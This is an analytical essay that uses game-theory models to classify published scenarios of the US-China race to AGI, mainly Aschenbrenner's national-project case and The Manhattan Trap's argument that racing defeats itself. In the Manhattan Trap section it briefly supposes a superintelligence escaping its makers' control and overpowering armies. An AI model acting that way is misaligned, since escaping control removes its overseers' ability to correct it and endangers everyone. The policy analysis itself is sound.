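# Published scenarios of great-power strategy on the path to AGI, and the games they assume

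## How to tell which game a scenario assumes

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do most or all of the cognitive work that matters economically or militarily. Artificial superintelligence (ASI) is AI much better than the best humans at nearly every cognitive task. Since 2024, researchers, think tanks and campaigners have published detailed accounts of how the United States and China might act as AI approaches and passes human ability. Some are stories with dated events. Others argue for a government crash programme, a treaty or threats of sabotage, and a few describe wargames in which people played the leaders.

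Nearly all of these scenarios contain the same decision. A government believes that a rival is close behind and must choose either to race, by pushing AI development at full speed, or to restrain, by holding development back for safety or under an agreement. The pressure to race comes from what a lead might be worth. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026, *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*) note that some writers expect the first state with superintelligence to be able to take over the world, and argue that even the possibility could set off an arms race.

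The government's choice depends on how it ranks four outcomes: it races while its rival holds back, both hold back, both race, or it holds back while its rival races. Authors seldom write down the ranking they assume, but their advice depends on it. Two writers who agree on every technical fact will still recommend opposite policies if one thinks Beijing would accept joint restraint and the other thinks it would cheat.

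### Four rankings, three questions

Game theory has names for the rankings that matter here, most of them taken from short stories that Oye (1985) retells in *Explaining Cooperation Under Anarchy*. In the prisoner's dilemma, each of two suspects does better by informing on the other, whatever the other does, but both serve less time if both keep quiet than if both inform. In the assurance game, also called a stag hunt or trust dilemma, hunters surround a stag and will all eat well if everyone holds position. If one leaves to chase a rabbit, the stag escapes, so each stays only if he expects the rest to stay. In chicken, two drivers head straight at each other. Each wants the other to swerve but would rather swerve than crash. In deadlock, which has no story, at least one side prefers a joint race to joint restraint, so no bargain exists that both would want.

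Three questions separate these games, and a reader can put them to any scenario:

- If this state were sure that its rival would restrain, would it restrain too?
- If it were sure that its rival would race, would it race?
- Does it prefer joint restraint to a joint race?

| Game | Ranking, best to worst | Restrains if sure the rival restrains? | Races if sure the rival races? | Prefers joint restraint to a joint race? |
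| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Prisoner's dilemma | race alone, joint restraint, joint race, restrain alone | No | Yes | Yes |
| Assurance | joint restraint, race alone, joint race, restrain alone | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Chicken | race alone, joint restraint, restrain alone, joint race | No | No | Yes |
| Deadlock | race alone, joint race, joint restraint, restrain alone | No | Yes | No |

The prisoner's dilemma sits one swap away from each of the others. Exchange its top two outcomes and it becomes an assurance game; exchange the bottom two and it becomes chicken; exchange the middle two and it becomes deadlock. So a quarrel over which game the AI race resembles often comes down to a single comparison, and it helps to find out which one. (A state can also answer yes, no, yes, in which case it restrains whatever the rival does. Oye calls this harmony, and it needs no agreement at all.)

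Identifying the game a scenario assumes requires knowing what its author thinks would happen if the rival did something else, which many texts leave out. The plot alone is not enough, because a race can occur in several games. Two states race in a prisoner's dilemma and in deadlock. They may also race in an assurance game, where joint racing is one of two equilibria (pairs of choices from which neither side gains by changing its own choice alone), or in chicken, if each wrongly expects the other to give way.

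*Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (Jervis 1978) reprints a British army memorandum of 1903 on whether to build a railway towards Seistan, near the border of Persia and Afghanistan. Its writer compared what would follow if Britain built alone, if Russia built alone and if both built, and favoured building. He didn't consider the case in which neither built, and Jervis points out that this strongly biased the analysis. An AI scenario that leaves out what Washington would do if China verifiably stopped has the same gap. The right entry in the table is then "unstated", because a guess from the ending would be worse than no entry.

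Sometimes a single phrase shows how a scenario assumes each side ranks the outcomes. In 2024 the investor and former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner dismissed a safety treaty by pointing to "the incentive (and the fear that others will act on this incentive)" to race ahead (quoted in the 2026 forum post *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*). An incentive to race ahead even when the rival is keeping the treaty implies a prisoner's dilemma. Fear that the rival will race ahead would, by itself, fit an assurance game just as well, since good enough proof of restraint would remove it. Aschenbrenner names both, so the prisoner's dilemma is the natural reading. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2025) calls the race to superintelligence a trust dilemma, in which each side would rather cooperate but does better to defect if the other defects. Both texts expect a race where there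 is no trust, but they differ on what the United States would want if it were sure that China had stopped.

### The security dilemma

States that both prefer joint restraint can still end up racing, and Jervis's article is the standard account of how. No authority stands above states to enforce their promises, and many of the things a state does to make itself safer make others less safe. Jervis calls this the security dilemma. Britain, for example, needed a navy large enough to keep its shipping lanes open, but any navy that could do so could also raid other countries' coasts and cut their trade, whatever the Admiralty intended. A neighbour that sees such a navy being built has reason to arm, and its arming then looks to the first state like proof of hostile intent.

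Jervis gives several reasons why a stag hunter might desert even though stag is everyone's first choice. The hunter may doubt that the others understand the situation or can control themselves at the sight of a rabbit, or he may suspect that they distrust someone else. Voicing these doubts makes the problem worse. If missing one meal means starvation, he may also chase the rabbit even when he trusts his companions. This is why the question in the table is what a state would do "if sure" of its rival's move. A state that would hold back if it were sure its rival would too might still race if it were only 90% sure and holding back alone would be disastrous enough.

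The two sides of the American debate over the hydrogen bomb disagreed about how badly a Soviet lead would hurt the United States. Opponents of a crash programme, Jervis writes, believed that the country had a wide enough margin to survive one. Advocates held that letting the Russians get the weapon first meant near-certain catastrophe. Someone in either camp could have preferred a world without the bomb, but only a country with that margin can wait to see what its rival does before acting.

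Jervis argues that the severity of the dilemma depends on whether attack is easier than defence and whether an observer can tell offensive preparations from defensive ones. He calls the situation doubly dangerous when attack is easier and the two kinds of preparation look alike, because even a state content with what it has must then behave like an aggressor. AI may well fit this description. The same chips and models could serve protection or conquest, and Rendall and colleagues observe that AI capabilities, unlike planes or missiles, are hard to count. It is much less clear whether attack has the advantage. That depends on whether a lead in AI would be a decisive advantage, one large enough to let its holder overpower or disarm every rival. Jervis was also writing about armies, fleets and missiles, so his categories apply to AI only by analogy.

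### What each game calls for

A prisoner's dilemma calls for enforcement because each side gains by cheating on a partner who complies. An agreement has to outweigh that gain, either through penalties or through repeated dealings in which a cheat forfeits later cooperation. Oye adds that, in practice, states must be able to detect a violation and change their own policy in response. Changing policy is hard when arms suppliers and defence planners have a stake in the existing one.

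In an assurance game, the solution is for the two sides to reassure each other. Inspections help, as does splitting one large bargain into small steps, so that a betrayal at any step does little harm. *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner’s Dilemma* argues that once both sides are sure of each other, a treaty does not strictly need enforcement, because neither wants to break it. This holds only while their preferences stay the same, and Jervis warns that even perfect inspection cannot guarantee that the other side will not turn aggressive later.

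Verification, which lets one party check that another is keeping an agreement, appears both in proposals that assume an assurance game and in those that assume a prisoner's dilemma, but its effect differs. In an assurance game, evidence that the rival is complying is itself a reason to comply. In a prisoner's dilemma, the same evidence also reveals an opportunity to get ahead by cheating, and inspection deters cheating only if detection brings a penalty. A treaty proposal that includes inspectors but no penalties therefore implicitly assumes an assurance game.

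In Chicken, a side wins by convincing its rival that it will not swerve. Jervis lists tactics for doing this, including binding oneself in advance and pretending not to understand the danger. Reassurance can backfire, because a state that shows it dreads a joint race encourages its rival to keep going. Repetition, which helps in the other two games, may hurt in Chicken. Oye notes that a driver who expects to meet the same opponent again may refuse to swerve now to build a reputation.

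Only changing the payoffs can resolve deadlock. That could mean making racing less attractive, making joint restraint more rewarding, or changing what leaders believe about the dangers. According to Oye, American negotiators attempted the last of these in the SALT I arms talks, when they tried to teach their Soviet counterparts the logic of mutual assured destruction. Changing the payoffs also helps in the other games. Bruns (2018) describes how swapping the ranking of particular outcomes turns a prisoner's dilemma into a stag hunt, and a stag hunt into a game with no conflict.

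Wagner, in *The Theory of Games and the Problem of International Cooperation*, argues that the prisoner's dilemma and the stag hunt, in which cooperation is possible but difficult, are usually poor models of the conflicts that people explain with them. Oye agrees and advises analysts who observe a conflict to consider deadlock before asking why a shared interest went unrealised. Likewise, if two governments race to develop AI, one possible explanation is deadlock, meaning that at least one of them prefers racing to mutual restraint.

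### Different games, changing games, mistaken games

So far both sides have ranked the outcomes the same way, but their rankings can differ. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, find that under some assumptions the leading state pauses because it fears catastrophe and expects to win anyway, while the trailing state races because it sees a small chance to overtake. *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* allows for a case in which only the favourite has deadlock preferences. A reader therefore has to ask the three questions separately for each state.

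In mixed cases, where the two states rank outcomes differently, the result depends on the particular pair of rankings and need not fall midway between the two games. Suppose the United States ranks outcomes as in an assurance game and China as in a prisoner's dilemma. China races whatever happens, the United States sees this and races too, and American reassurance doesn't help. If the United States instead has the chicken ranking, it yields and China races alone. Jervis's cautionary example is British policy towards Hitler. British leaders had learned from the First World War how frightened states provoke each other, and they treated Germany, an aggressor, as a frightened state.

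The game can also change from one stage of a scenario to the next. Oye contrasts military budgets, which governments set every year under much the same conditions, with a surprise attack, which alters everything that follows. The threat of later retaliation restrains a state when it sets its budget, but has little force when it is considering a surprise attack. AI development might resemble the budgets at first and the attack later. In *A Prisoner’s Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025) treat the arrival of AGI as a one-time event that ends the game. They find a prisoner's dilemma if the gain from being first exceeds the shared risk, and otherwise a coordination game of the assurance type. A serious accident partway through a scenario could thus move two states towards assurance, and a sudden rise in the perceived value of a lead could move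 them back.

Finally, leaders act on the payoffs they perceive, and they may misread both their own and their rival's. The psychologist Scott Plous studied this in the nuclear arms race, using survey data from the United States Senate and from people standing in for the Soviet political elite, along with public declarations from both countries (*Perceptual Illusions and Military Realities*, 1985). In *The Nuclear Arms Race* (1993), he called the resulting pattern a perceptual dilemma, in which both sides prefer mutual reductions to every other outcome and consider disarming alone the worst, but each thinks the other wants a one-sided advantage. Two states in an assurance game then behave as if they were in a prisoner's dilemma.

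The evidence is weaker on the Soviet side, where stand-ins answered the questions. More generally, stated preferences can mislead. Jervis advises a state that wants cooperation to play down what it would gain by exploiting the other, but a state that intends to cheat has the same reason to do so. Speeches in favour of joint restraint, from Washington or Beijing, are therefore poor evidence of how a government ranks the outcomes. Steps that reduce its own ability to exploit its rival are better evidence, because a government that intended to cheat would lose by taking them.

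### Forecasts, recommendations and exercises

The three questions also mean something slightly different in each kind of published text. In a forecast, authors say what they expect governments to do, so the ranking is the one they attribute to leaders. A forecast that ends in a race is not an endorsement of one, and may be meant as a warning. In a recommendation, authors say what governments ought to do, and they may think that leaders have the wrong ranking now but could adopt a better one. Evidence that today's officials want to race would therefore count much less against a recommendation of restraint, which is meant to change their minds, than against a forecast of restraint. An exercise records what people chose when they played officials, companies or AIs, and those choices reflect the players and the designers' rules as much as the world.

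Several texts combine forecast and recommendation. Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness* (2024) forecasts a fast approach to superintelligence and urges the United States to get there first. The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, in a 2024 report quoted by Rendall and colleagues, recommended that Congress set up a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project to acquire AGI. *The Manhattan Trap* argues in response that such a race defeats itself. *AI 2027* (2025), by Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues, is a narrative forecast with two endings, a race and a slowdown. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, proposes Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), in which states deter a rival's bid for AI dominance by threatening to sabotage it. The Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence* (October 2025) calls for a prohibition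 until scientists broadly agree that development can be safe and the public supports it, and other campaigners have drafted treaties to halt the technology. *AI 2040: Plan A* sets out a verified slowdown. AGI wargames, or tabletop exercises, have no thesis, but their designers decide in advance which moves players can make and what players must give up to make them.

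## The case for a United States national AGI project

Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness* makes the best-known case for a national AGI project, a government-led or government-controlled effort to build AGI first. He had worked on OpenAI's Superalignment team, which studied how to control AI smarter than people. Axios cautioned in *Leopold Aschenbrenner's "Situational Awareness"* (2024) that his 165 pages of essays relied on "lots of speculation and projection".

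Much of the case is a forecast. In *The Project*, the chapter on the government's role, Aschenbrenner predicts that the US government will take charge of AGI by 2027 or 2028, whether or not that turns out well. He calls this main claim descriptive, but he also calls a government project the only sane option and wants it to start early.

### From automated research to a government takeover

The argument starts with AI that can do AI research. Aschenbrenner calls AGI by 2027 "strikingly plausible", and once it exists, a developer can run many copies of it. He imagines a hundred million copies making a decade's advances in a year. He expects this feedback, which he calls an intelligence explosion, to be under way by 2028 or 2029 and to produce superintelligence by 2030. Lab insiders told Jeremie and Edouard Harris of Gladstone AI that the leading companies have much the same plan, which is to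 build AI agents that automate research, use them to build better agents, and repeat (Harris and Harris, 2025, *America's Superintelligence Project*). These interviews don't show that the plan will work, but they suggest that Aschenbrenner is not alone in expecting AI to automate AI research.

In *The Free World Must Prevail*, Aschenbrenner uses the 1991 Gulf War to illustrate the military advantage that superintelligence could bring. Iraq had the world's fourth-largest army and plenty of time to dig in, but the American-led coalition was 20 to 30 years ahead in technology and won the ground war in 100 hours. The coalition lost 292 people and 31 tanks, while Iraq lost 20,000 to 50,000 people and more than 3,000 tanks. Superintelligent researchers might compress a century of military progress into less than a decade, so he thinks a lead of one to three years could give as great an advantage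 as the coalition had. If the jump from human-level to superhuman AI is quick enough, a lead of months might be enough.

He extends the claim to rivals with nuclear weapons, arguing that better sensors would find their submarines, swarms of tiny drones would disable their missiles, and robot factories would build thousands of interceptors. This part of his argument rests on a list of possible inventions. The Gulf War doesn't support it, because Iraq had no nuclear weapons.

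The case for a crash programme assumes that China could compete. In 2024 Aschenbrenner rated Chinese models as level, at best, with those of second-tier American companies, but he thought China could catch up. It could already make chips of the same generation as Nvidia's A100, at perhaps two to three times the cost for a given performance, and over the previous decade it had built roughly as much new generating capacity as the United States has in total. It could also steal American algorithms, and so wipe out a lead that he expected to be worth as much, within a few years, as a computing cluster ten or even a hundred times larger.

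Aschenbrenner rejects the objection that stolen methods are useless without hands-on experience. He argues that Chinese engineers already have that experience from training their own large models, and that someone could explain the missing methods in a one-hour call. A thief who took the model weights, the numbers that make up a trained AI, wouldn't need the methods.

Aschenbrenner's case for government involvement begins with security. He doubts that any private company could protect its model weights once they became a top target of Chinese intelligence. Adequate protection would require extreme vetting and constant monitoring of researchers, as well as physical security for data centres that only a government can provide. He adds that no chief executive or non-profit board should command what would be the most powerful weapon in the world. Competing companies would also struggle to slow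 down together when safety required it.

Aschenbrenner compares the government takeover he expects with March 2020, when a country that had been ignoring Covid shut down within weeks and Congress appropriated trillions of dollars. A frightening demonstration of AI hacking or the discovery of Chinese spies in an AI lab could trigger it. The companies would then merge more or less voluntarily, or form a joint venture that works with the Pentagon much as Boeing does, and a few hundred researchers would move to a secure site. *Aschenbrenner's Receipts* records that by May 2026 there had been no merger, no trillions from Congress and no coordinated coalition of democracies. *America's AI Action Plan After One Year*, from the Wilson Center, lists the White House's priorities in January 2026 as fewer barriers to innovation, energy and technology exports. His forecast runs to 2028, so it could still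 come true.

### Spending a lead on safety

Aschenbrenner wants a lead for safety as well as for victory. He expects the intelligence explosion to endanger even the country that starts it, because its engineers will have to control AI systems much smarter than themselves. In *The Free World Must Prevail*, he argues that a leading country could use its extra time to reduce this danger. The country might pause for six months in the middle of the explosion to check that its AIs are trustworthy, or move a large share of its compute (the chips and data centres that train and run AI) from making AI more capable to making it safe.

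Whether a country can pause AGI development and keep its lead depends on the size of that lead. A country two years ahead can pause for six months and still be 18 months ahead, but a country two months ahead would fall behind. Aschenbrenner predicts that with a two-month lead, the United States would race through the intelligence explosion at full speed for fear that China was doing the same. He thinks that even a narrow American win would then probably be pyrrhic. He proposes the national project as a way to lengthen the lead from two months to two years. Better security would stop China from keeping up by theft, and merging the American companies would remove the domestic competitors who would otherwise overtake any company that paused.

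In the last step, once it is clear that the United States will win, Washington offers terms to China and its other adversaries. They give up their own superintelligence projects and accept safety rules. In return they get a share of the peaceful benefits, along with American promises not to interfere in their affairs or use superintelligence offensively against them. Aschenbrenner's precedent is the nuclear bargain, in which the United States helped other countries with civilian nuclear power in exchange for a non-proliferation regime. But by the time the Non-Proliferation Treaty opened for signature in 1968, both the Soviet Union and China had the bomb. The treaty mostly restrained countries without nuclear weapons, whereas Aschenbrenner needs an offer that would stop the main rival.

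### Official and later versions

The idea reached Congress five months after the essays appeared, when the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *2024 Annual Report to Congress*, sent on 19 November, made a Manhattan Project-style AGI programme its first recommendation. The *Comprehensive List of the Commission's 2024 Recommendations* defines AGI as AI that would surpass the sharpest human minds at every task, which is closer to superintelligence. Under the proposal, Congress would give the executive branch multi-year authority to contract with AI, cloud and data-centre companies. The secretary of defense would assign a "DX rating" to the supplies they need, to give the project national priority.

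In January 2025 the Special Competitive Studies Project, in the memo *Artificial General Intelligence (AGI)*, urged the president to organise several "moonshot" programmes, again on the model of the Manhattan Project, to win the AGI competition with China. Harris and Harris published their study that April, after a year studying how a superintelligence project could work and how it might fail. They are much more worried than the Commission about what an adversary would do to such a project. A former special forces operator told them that an attack costing $20,000 to $30,000 could disable a $2 billion data centre, and the site's head of security said repairs would take six months or more. The method is redacted in the published copy, so outsiders cannot check the estimate.

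These authors agree on the rival but propose different projects. The wartime Manhattan Project was so secret that Congress and the vice-president did not know about it. Aschenbrenner would keep the researchers and their work under guard but would involve Congress, and he suggests that the Senate confirm the key officials. Harris and Harris conclude, as did everyone they consulted, that nobody could hide the project's existence, because a large enough data centre uses too much power. Spreading the work over several sites would not help, since intelligence specialists told them that the links between the sites would be too vulnerable. Harris and Harris would protect the technology itself while publicly committing the United States to democratic oversight, partly because they expect this to win over other countries. The Commission's recommendation does not mention secrecy.

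Aschenbrenner's version has the tightest central control, with a merged laboratory and a single chain of command. The Commission would pay companies to pursue a national goal without asking them to merge. Harris and Harris propose a public-private partnership overseen by the Department of Energy. Most of the energy, defence and national security specialists they asked, including some in government, thought officials would run the daily work badly. Cost is another reason against a purely public project. The largest cloud companies were expected to spend $300 billion on infrastructure in 2025, nearly a fifth of federal discretionary spending, and the project would need more than that each year. Harris and Harris would therefore let private investors earn returns from any of the project's products that are safe to sell, while the government paid for security, oversight and research on controlling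 AI. They also want it to be possible to halt development if spies get in or if superintelligence looks too hard to control.

Aschenbrenner gives allies the largest role. His model is the Quebec Agreement, the secret wartime pact in which Churchill and Roosevelt pooled their nuclear work and agreed not to use the weapons against each other. He would bring in Britain for DeepMind, Japan and South Korea for their place in the chip supply chain, and NATO members for their industry. He expects the partners to restrain one another's use of superintelligence. For Harris and Harris, allies mainly receive benefits in exchange for staying aligned with the American effort. The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission does not mention allies in its AGI recommendation, although its quantum technology recommendation, in the same list, mentions working with international partners.

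### Which game the proponents assume

Aschenbrenner dismisses a safety treaty because a signatory could too easily break out of it, which suggests a prisoner's dilemma. In a note to *The Free World Must Prevail*, he contrasts two kinds of arms control. In the 1980s the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to large cuts but kept thousands of warheads each, so a country that secretly built more would still have faced devastating retaliation. In a world with no nuclear weapons, a country that secretly built even a small arsenal could dominate everyone. He thinks AI in a period of rapid progress would resemble the second case. If a lead of a few months is decisive, a short secret programme could be enough to win, and each side would be tempted to start one even if it believed the other was complying.

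So the answer to the first of the three questions is no. The answer to the second is yes, because he expects the United States to race if China does. On the third, he never compares a joint race with a treaty that held. He objects to a treaty because he thinks it would fail. But he describes a close race as a route to the brink of self-destruction, which suggests that he would prefer joint restraint if he could get it, as a prisoner's dilemma requires.

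Other passages suggest deadlock more. He writes that the United States "must win" and that if it and its allies lose, "we risk it all". Preferring American victory to joint restraint is consistent with both deadlock and a prisoner's dilemma, because racing alone ranks first in each. The games differ in whether the United States prefers a joint race to joint restraint, which depends on its odds in the race. Let a controlled American victory be worth 1, a Chinese victory or a loss of control 0, and joint restraint some value *r* in between. If *p* is the chance that a joint race ends in a controlled American victory, the race is worth *p*. The United States then faces a prisoner's dilemma if *p* is smaller than *r*, assuming that it would still race alone if it could, and deadlock if *p* is larger than *r*.

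Suppose, for illustration, that *r* is 0.5, and that the United States has a 0.2 chance of a controlled victory with a two-month lead and a 0.8 chance with a two-year lead. Without any change in its values, the US government would want a treaty if its lead were two months and refuse one if its lead were two years. Aschenbrenner's plan is to move from the shorter lead to the longer one. Success would therefore make Washington less interested in joint restraint, and a Chinese government that foresaw this would have reason to seek a bargain early or to disrupt the project before the lead grew.

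The table shows how each text ranks the outcomes for the United States. Several entries are inferences from its arguments.

| Text | Restrains if sure China restrains? | Races if sure China races? | Prefers joint restraint to a joint race? | Game for the United States |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Aschenbrenner, close race | No | Yes | Probably | Prisoner's dilemma |
| Aschenbrenner, large American lead | No, apart from pauses for its own safety | Yes | Probably not | Deadlock |
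| U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission | Unstated | Yes | Unstated | Unstated |
| Harris and Harris | Possibly, with verification that does not yet exist | Yes, unless control looks hopeless | Unstated | Prisoner's dilemma or assurance |

Under the deal Aschenbrenner would offer from a large lead, the United States would keep its superintelligence while other countries gave up theirs, so the restraint would not be joint. He expects China to accept because it would know that it could not win. China would then be like the driver who swerves in a game of chicken, but with some compensation for doing so. That game leaves out a third option, which is to attack. Aschenbrenner himself expects strong incentives for a first strike before one side pulls irreversibly ahead, and he intends the offer partly to head off a last-ditch attempt at sabotage. The offer also depends on a promise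 that nobody could enforce, because a country that can disarm every rival can also break its word to them. China would have to trust the United States when it was least able to protect itself.

It is harder to tell which game Harris and Harris assume. They report that no national security professional they spoke to takes cooperation with China or Russia seriously, and they point to Russia's violations of the treaty on intermediate-range missiles and China's refusal to discuss its nuclear build-up. To get around this lack of trust, they propose that the project help to develop tamper-proof monitoring and remote shut-down for AI chips, so that each side could check the other without relying on its good faith. The United States has the preferences of an assurance game if proof of the other side's restraint would make it stop too, and those of a prisoner's dilemma if it would use that proof to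 get ahead unopposed. Harris and Harris say only that verification would open diplomatic options. They also want the United States to be able to choose not to build superintelligence at all if it proves uncontrollable, which is hard to reconcile with simply wanting to win.

### Whether the project would use up its own lead

The plan needs a lead long enough to spend, but a visible American crash programme gives China a reason to hurry. A small sum shows what has to go right:

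*time available for safety = present lead + time gained through the project − time lost because the rival speeds up − lead that must remain at the end*

If superintelligence takes two years to turn into decisive military power, a country with a two-year lead cannot pause at all without giving up the advantage. If it takes only a few months, the country can pause for longer, but misjudging the rival's progress by a few months could then be fatal, so a prudent government would keep a large part of its lead in reserve. Faster AI progress also makes a pause riskier. At Aschenbrenner's rate of a decade's progress in a year, a rival that already has automated researchers would make five years of progress during a six-month American pause.

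*The Manhattan Trap* concludes from problems of this kind that the race is self-defeating. Proponents of a national project mainly answer that China will race whatever the United States does. In 2024 Aschenbrenner thought Beijing had not yet woken up to AGI, but he expected trillion-dollar computing clusters and soaring AI revenues to change that. A government project would then add little to the alarm that private companies had already caused. A year later Harris and Harris argued that the race had already begun. They cited a Chinese investment of one trillion yuan in AI infrastructure, and reports that the AI company DeepSeek had taken some employees' passports and that local officials were screening its potential investors.

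This evidence does not fully support the conclusion Harris and Harris draw from it. They value the investment at $275 billion by adjusting for lower Chinese prices, while most reports put it at $137 billion. Whichever figure is right, ordinary commercial AI also needs data centres, and a government may guard a successful company without having decided to build superintelligence. Harris and Harris also predict that China would accelerate its programmes in response to an American project, but they doubt that it could push much harder than it already does. These claims cannot both be entirely true. If China can accelerate, the United States would lose some of its lead by starting the project.

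Their second answer is more persuasive. They argue that the United States has no real lead to lose until it secures its laboratories, because an advance that China can copy helps both countries. Former National Security Agency officers told them that the most likely outcome on the current path is that China steals the model of an American company nearing superintelligence, sabotages the company's data centres and finishes the work itself. If that is right, tighter security could gain the United States more time than it loses to Chinese acceleration. This argument is also why they would secure the research before pushing towards superintelligence.

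Harris and Harris also want to slow China down, because they do not expect security and speed to be enough. They want American agencies to disrupt Chinese AI projects from the beginning. They accept that the contest could escalate without limit, possibly to nuclear war, but think mutual sabotage is more likely. They reply to critics that private companies approaching superintelligence would provoke sabotage as well. But secret operations against Chinese laboratories would probably make Beijing less willing to accept the terms Aschenbrenner hopes to offer, and would give it another reason to strike first.

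Even a long lead helps only if the people in charge agree to use it to slow down. Aschenbrenner imagines them deciding whether to delay a training run by three months because safety measurements are ambiguous, just as they receive intelligence that China has stolen the weights and is racing ahead. He is not confident that a government would handle this well, only that start-ups would do worse. Harris and Harris expect a strong temptation to apply superficial fixes and carry on, and would give specialists in AI control a direct line to the project's leaders. That would help the leaders notice a danger, but they might still not stop if they believed that doing so would let China overtake them.

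The strongest part of the case is the argument for securing the existing laboratories, which Harris and Harris recommend even if the government never starts a national project. Guarding model weights need not alarm a rival as much as a declared race to superintelligence would. A government that expected a treaty would want the same protection, since a third country could use stolen weights to break out.

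## The argument that racing defeats the racer's own aims

To succeed, a national project would have to beat China, control what it built and leave American democracy intact. In *The Manhattan Trap*, written in December 2024, Corin Katzke of the research group Convergence Analysis and Gideon Futerman of Oxford argue that racing endangers all three aims. They accept two assumptions behind the case for racing and try to show that, if these are true, a race is too dangerous to pursue.

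### From two assumptions to three dangers

The first assumption is that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage. Katzke and Futerman think this requires a sudden jump in capability, because if progress were gradual, rivals would keep up or intervene before the leader gained that advantage. Superintelligence would also have to defeat existing deterrents, above all a rival's ability to retaliate with nuclear weapons. The second assumption is that states are rational, understand what superintelligence could do and put their own survival first. They would build it to avoid being at a rival's mercy, not to expand.

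Together these assumptions create a danger of war. If an American system could cancel China's nuclear deterrent, the Chinese government would see the project as a threat to its existence and might attack before it was finished. It might believe that cyberattacks, conventional strikes on data centres and chip factories, or even a small nuclear strike would not start a wider war. Katzke and Futerman reject three ways the United States might avoid this risk. If China did not understand the stakes, it would not be racing, and the United States would have no defensive reason to race. The project would probably be too large to hide. And if China held back because it thought it had a good enough chance of winning, the race would be close, with no time to spare for safety.

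They take no position on how likely people are to lose control of a superintelligence. But they argue that the first assumption makes the danger worse, because a system that could defeat the armies of great powers would threaten its makers if it escaped their control. A sudden jump in capability would also leave little time to replace control methods that had stopped working, and a race would draw researchers away from that task.

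The third danger is to liberal democracy. Whoever controlled a system stronger than any foreign army would also have an advantage over every institution at home, which would make a coup much easier. AI Frontiers' *Why Racing to Artificial Superintelligence Would Undermine America’s National Security* (2025), a version of the paper for policy readers, adds that Congress could not meaningfully oversee an agency with that much power, and courts could not enforce rulings against it.

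### The payoff that has to change

The game can still be a prisoner's dilemma even if a joint race would be terrible for both sides. It becomes a trust dilemma only if racing alone is also worse for the racer than joint restraint. Katzke and Futerman think the three dangers make it worse, because even a lone racer could start a war, lose control of its system or lose its democracy. Formal models, such as the one in Root's *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (2026), also suggest that adding shared risks to a race could make cooperation possible.

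Some of the danger, however, comes from competition. A state with no rival close behind could spend more time on safety, although one that was cheating on an agreement would want to finish before anyone noticed. The threat to democracy would remain, as would the threat of attack if the rival found out. The case for a trust dilemma depends on how much danger remains when only one state is racing, which Katzke and Futerman do not estimate separately.

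The argument also depends heavily on the assumption that states care only about survival. In the paper's example, the United States sees a 10% risk of losing control if it builds superintelligence and a 20% chance that China will build it if the United States does not. It considers these outcomes equally bad, so it builds. If it were sure that China would not build, it would hold back, because only building would carry a risk. In this example, victory is valuable only as protection from China. A government that also wanted dominance or wealth might still accept the 10% risk.

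Katzke and Futerman argue that verification could be far from perfect, because joint restraint is so much better than a joint race. Their illustrative payoffs are 10 for joint restraint, 2 for racing alone, 1 for a joint race and 0 for restraining alone. (The printed table gives a trust dilemma only if the column player's payoff comes first in each cell.) The confidence a state needs before restraint pays is

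*needed confidence = a / (a + b)*

where *a* is how much worse it is to restrain alone than to join the race, and *b* is how much better joint restraint is than racing alone. Here *a* is 1 and *b* is 8, so a state should restrain if it thinks its rival is more than one-ninth likely to do the same. It would then hold back even at odds of nearly eight to one that the rival was racing.

A payoff of 0 for restraining alone is hard to believe for a state whose worst fear is to be at a rival's mercy. If the payoff is −71 instead, *a* rises to 72 and the needed confidence to 90%. The game is still a trust dilemma, but inspectors would have to be much more reliable. A decisive advantage makes both a joint race and stopping alone more frightening. The Lowy Institute describes a "suicide region" in which Washington and Beijing both know that the technology is unsafe but fear the other's lead more.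 This can happen in a trust dilemma too, so persuading both governments of the danger would not be enough to stop them.

### Would China attack before the race was won?

IAPS's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* separates two predictions that a forecast of war needs: that China will expect an American superintelligence to leave it almost powerless, and that China will act on that expectation. Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, notes that great powers facing such threats have sometimes started preventive wars. Rendall and colleagues cite the Cuban missile crisis as a case where the United States was willing to risk nuclear war. President Kennedy put the chance of nuclear war at between one in three and even.

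Photographs revealed the missiles in Cuba, but a data centre training a superintelligence might look like any other. Rendall and colleagues draw on *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, by Burdette and Demelash, and find it hard to imagine either country attacking a nuclear-armed rival over activity that seems harmless. They expect policymakers without concrete evidence of superintelligence to dismiss it as science fiction. An obvious intelligence explosion could change policymakers' minds, but if it were as fast as the first assumption requires, the evidence might come too late for an attack.

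*The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025) gives further grounds for doubt. Karl Mueller, one of the contributors, suggests that China might let the Americans get to AGI first, copy their work and try to put it to better use, in which case attacking the source of that work would make little sense. Chinese leaders might also doubt that Washington could control an AGI built by a private laboratory. Mueller adds that crippling the large American AI industry by force would take more than a few small strikes, and that American nuclear weapons help to deter anything bigger. The cheap attack on a data centre that an expert described to Harris and Harris would disable only one of many American sites.

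A Chinese attack is possible, but the evidence does not show that it is the most likely outcome. Katzke and Futerman's argument requires only that the risk be significant, and they argue that avoiding it creates another problem. China has less reason to attack if its spies can steal American research, but the theft also lets China keep pace, so the race stays close.

Alternatively, China might understand the threat and be unable to catch up, yet still not attack because it fears retaliation. The paper's model treats subjugation as a worst case, as bad as destruction, but a government might prefer subordination to nuclear war, especially if it hoped the subordination would be incomplete. Aschenbrenner's offer to Beijing depends on this preference.

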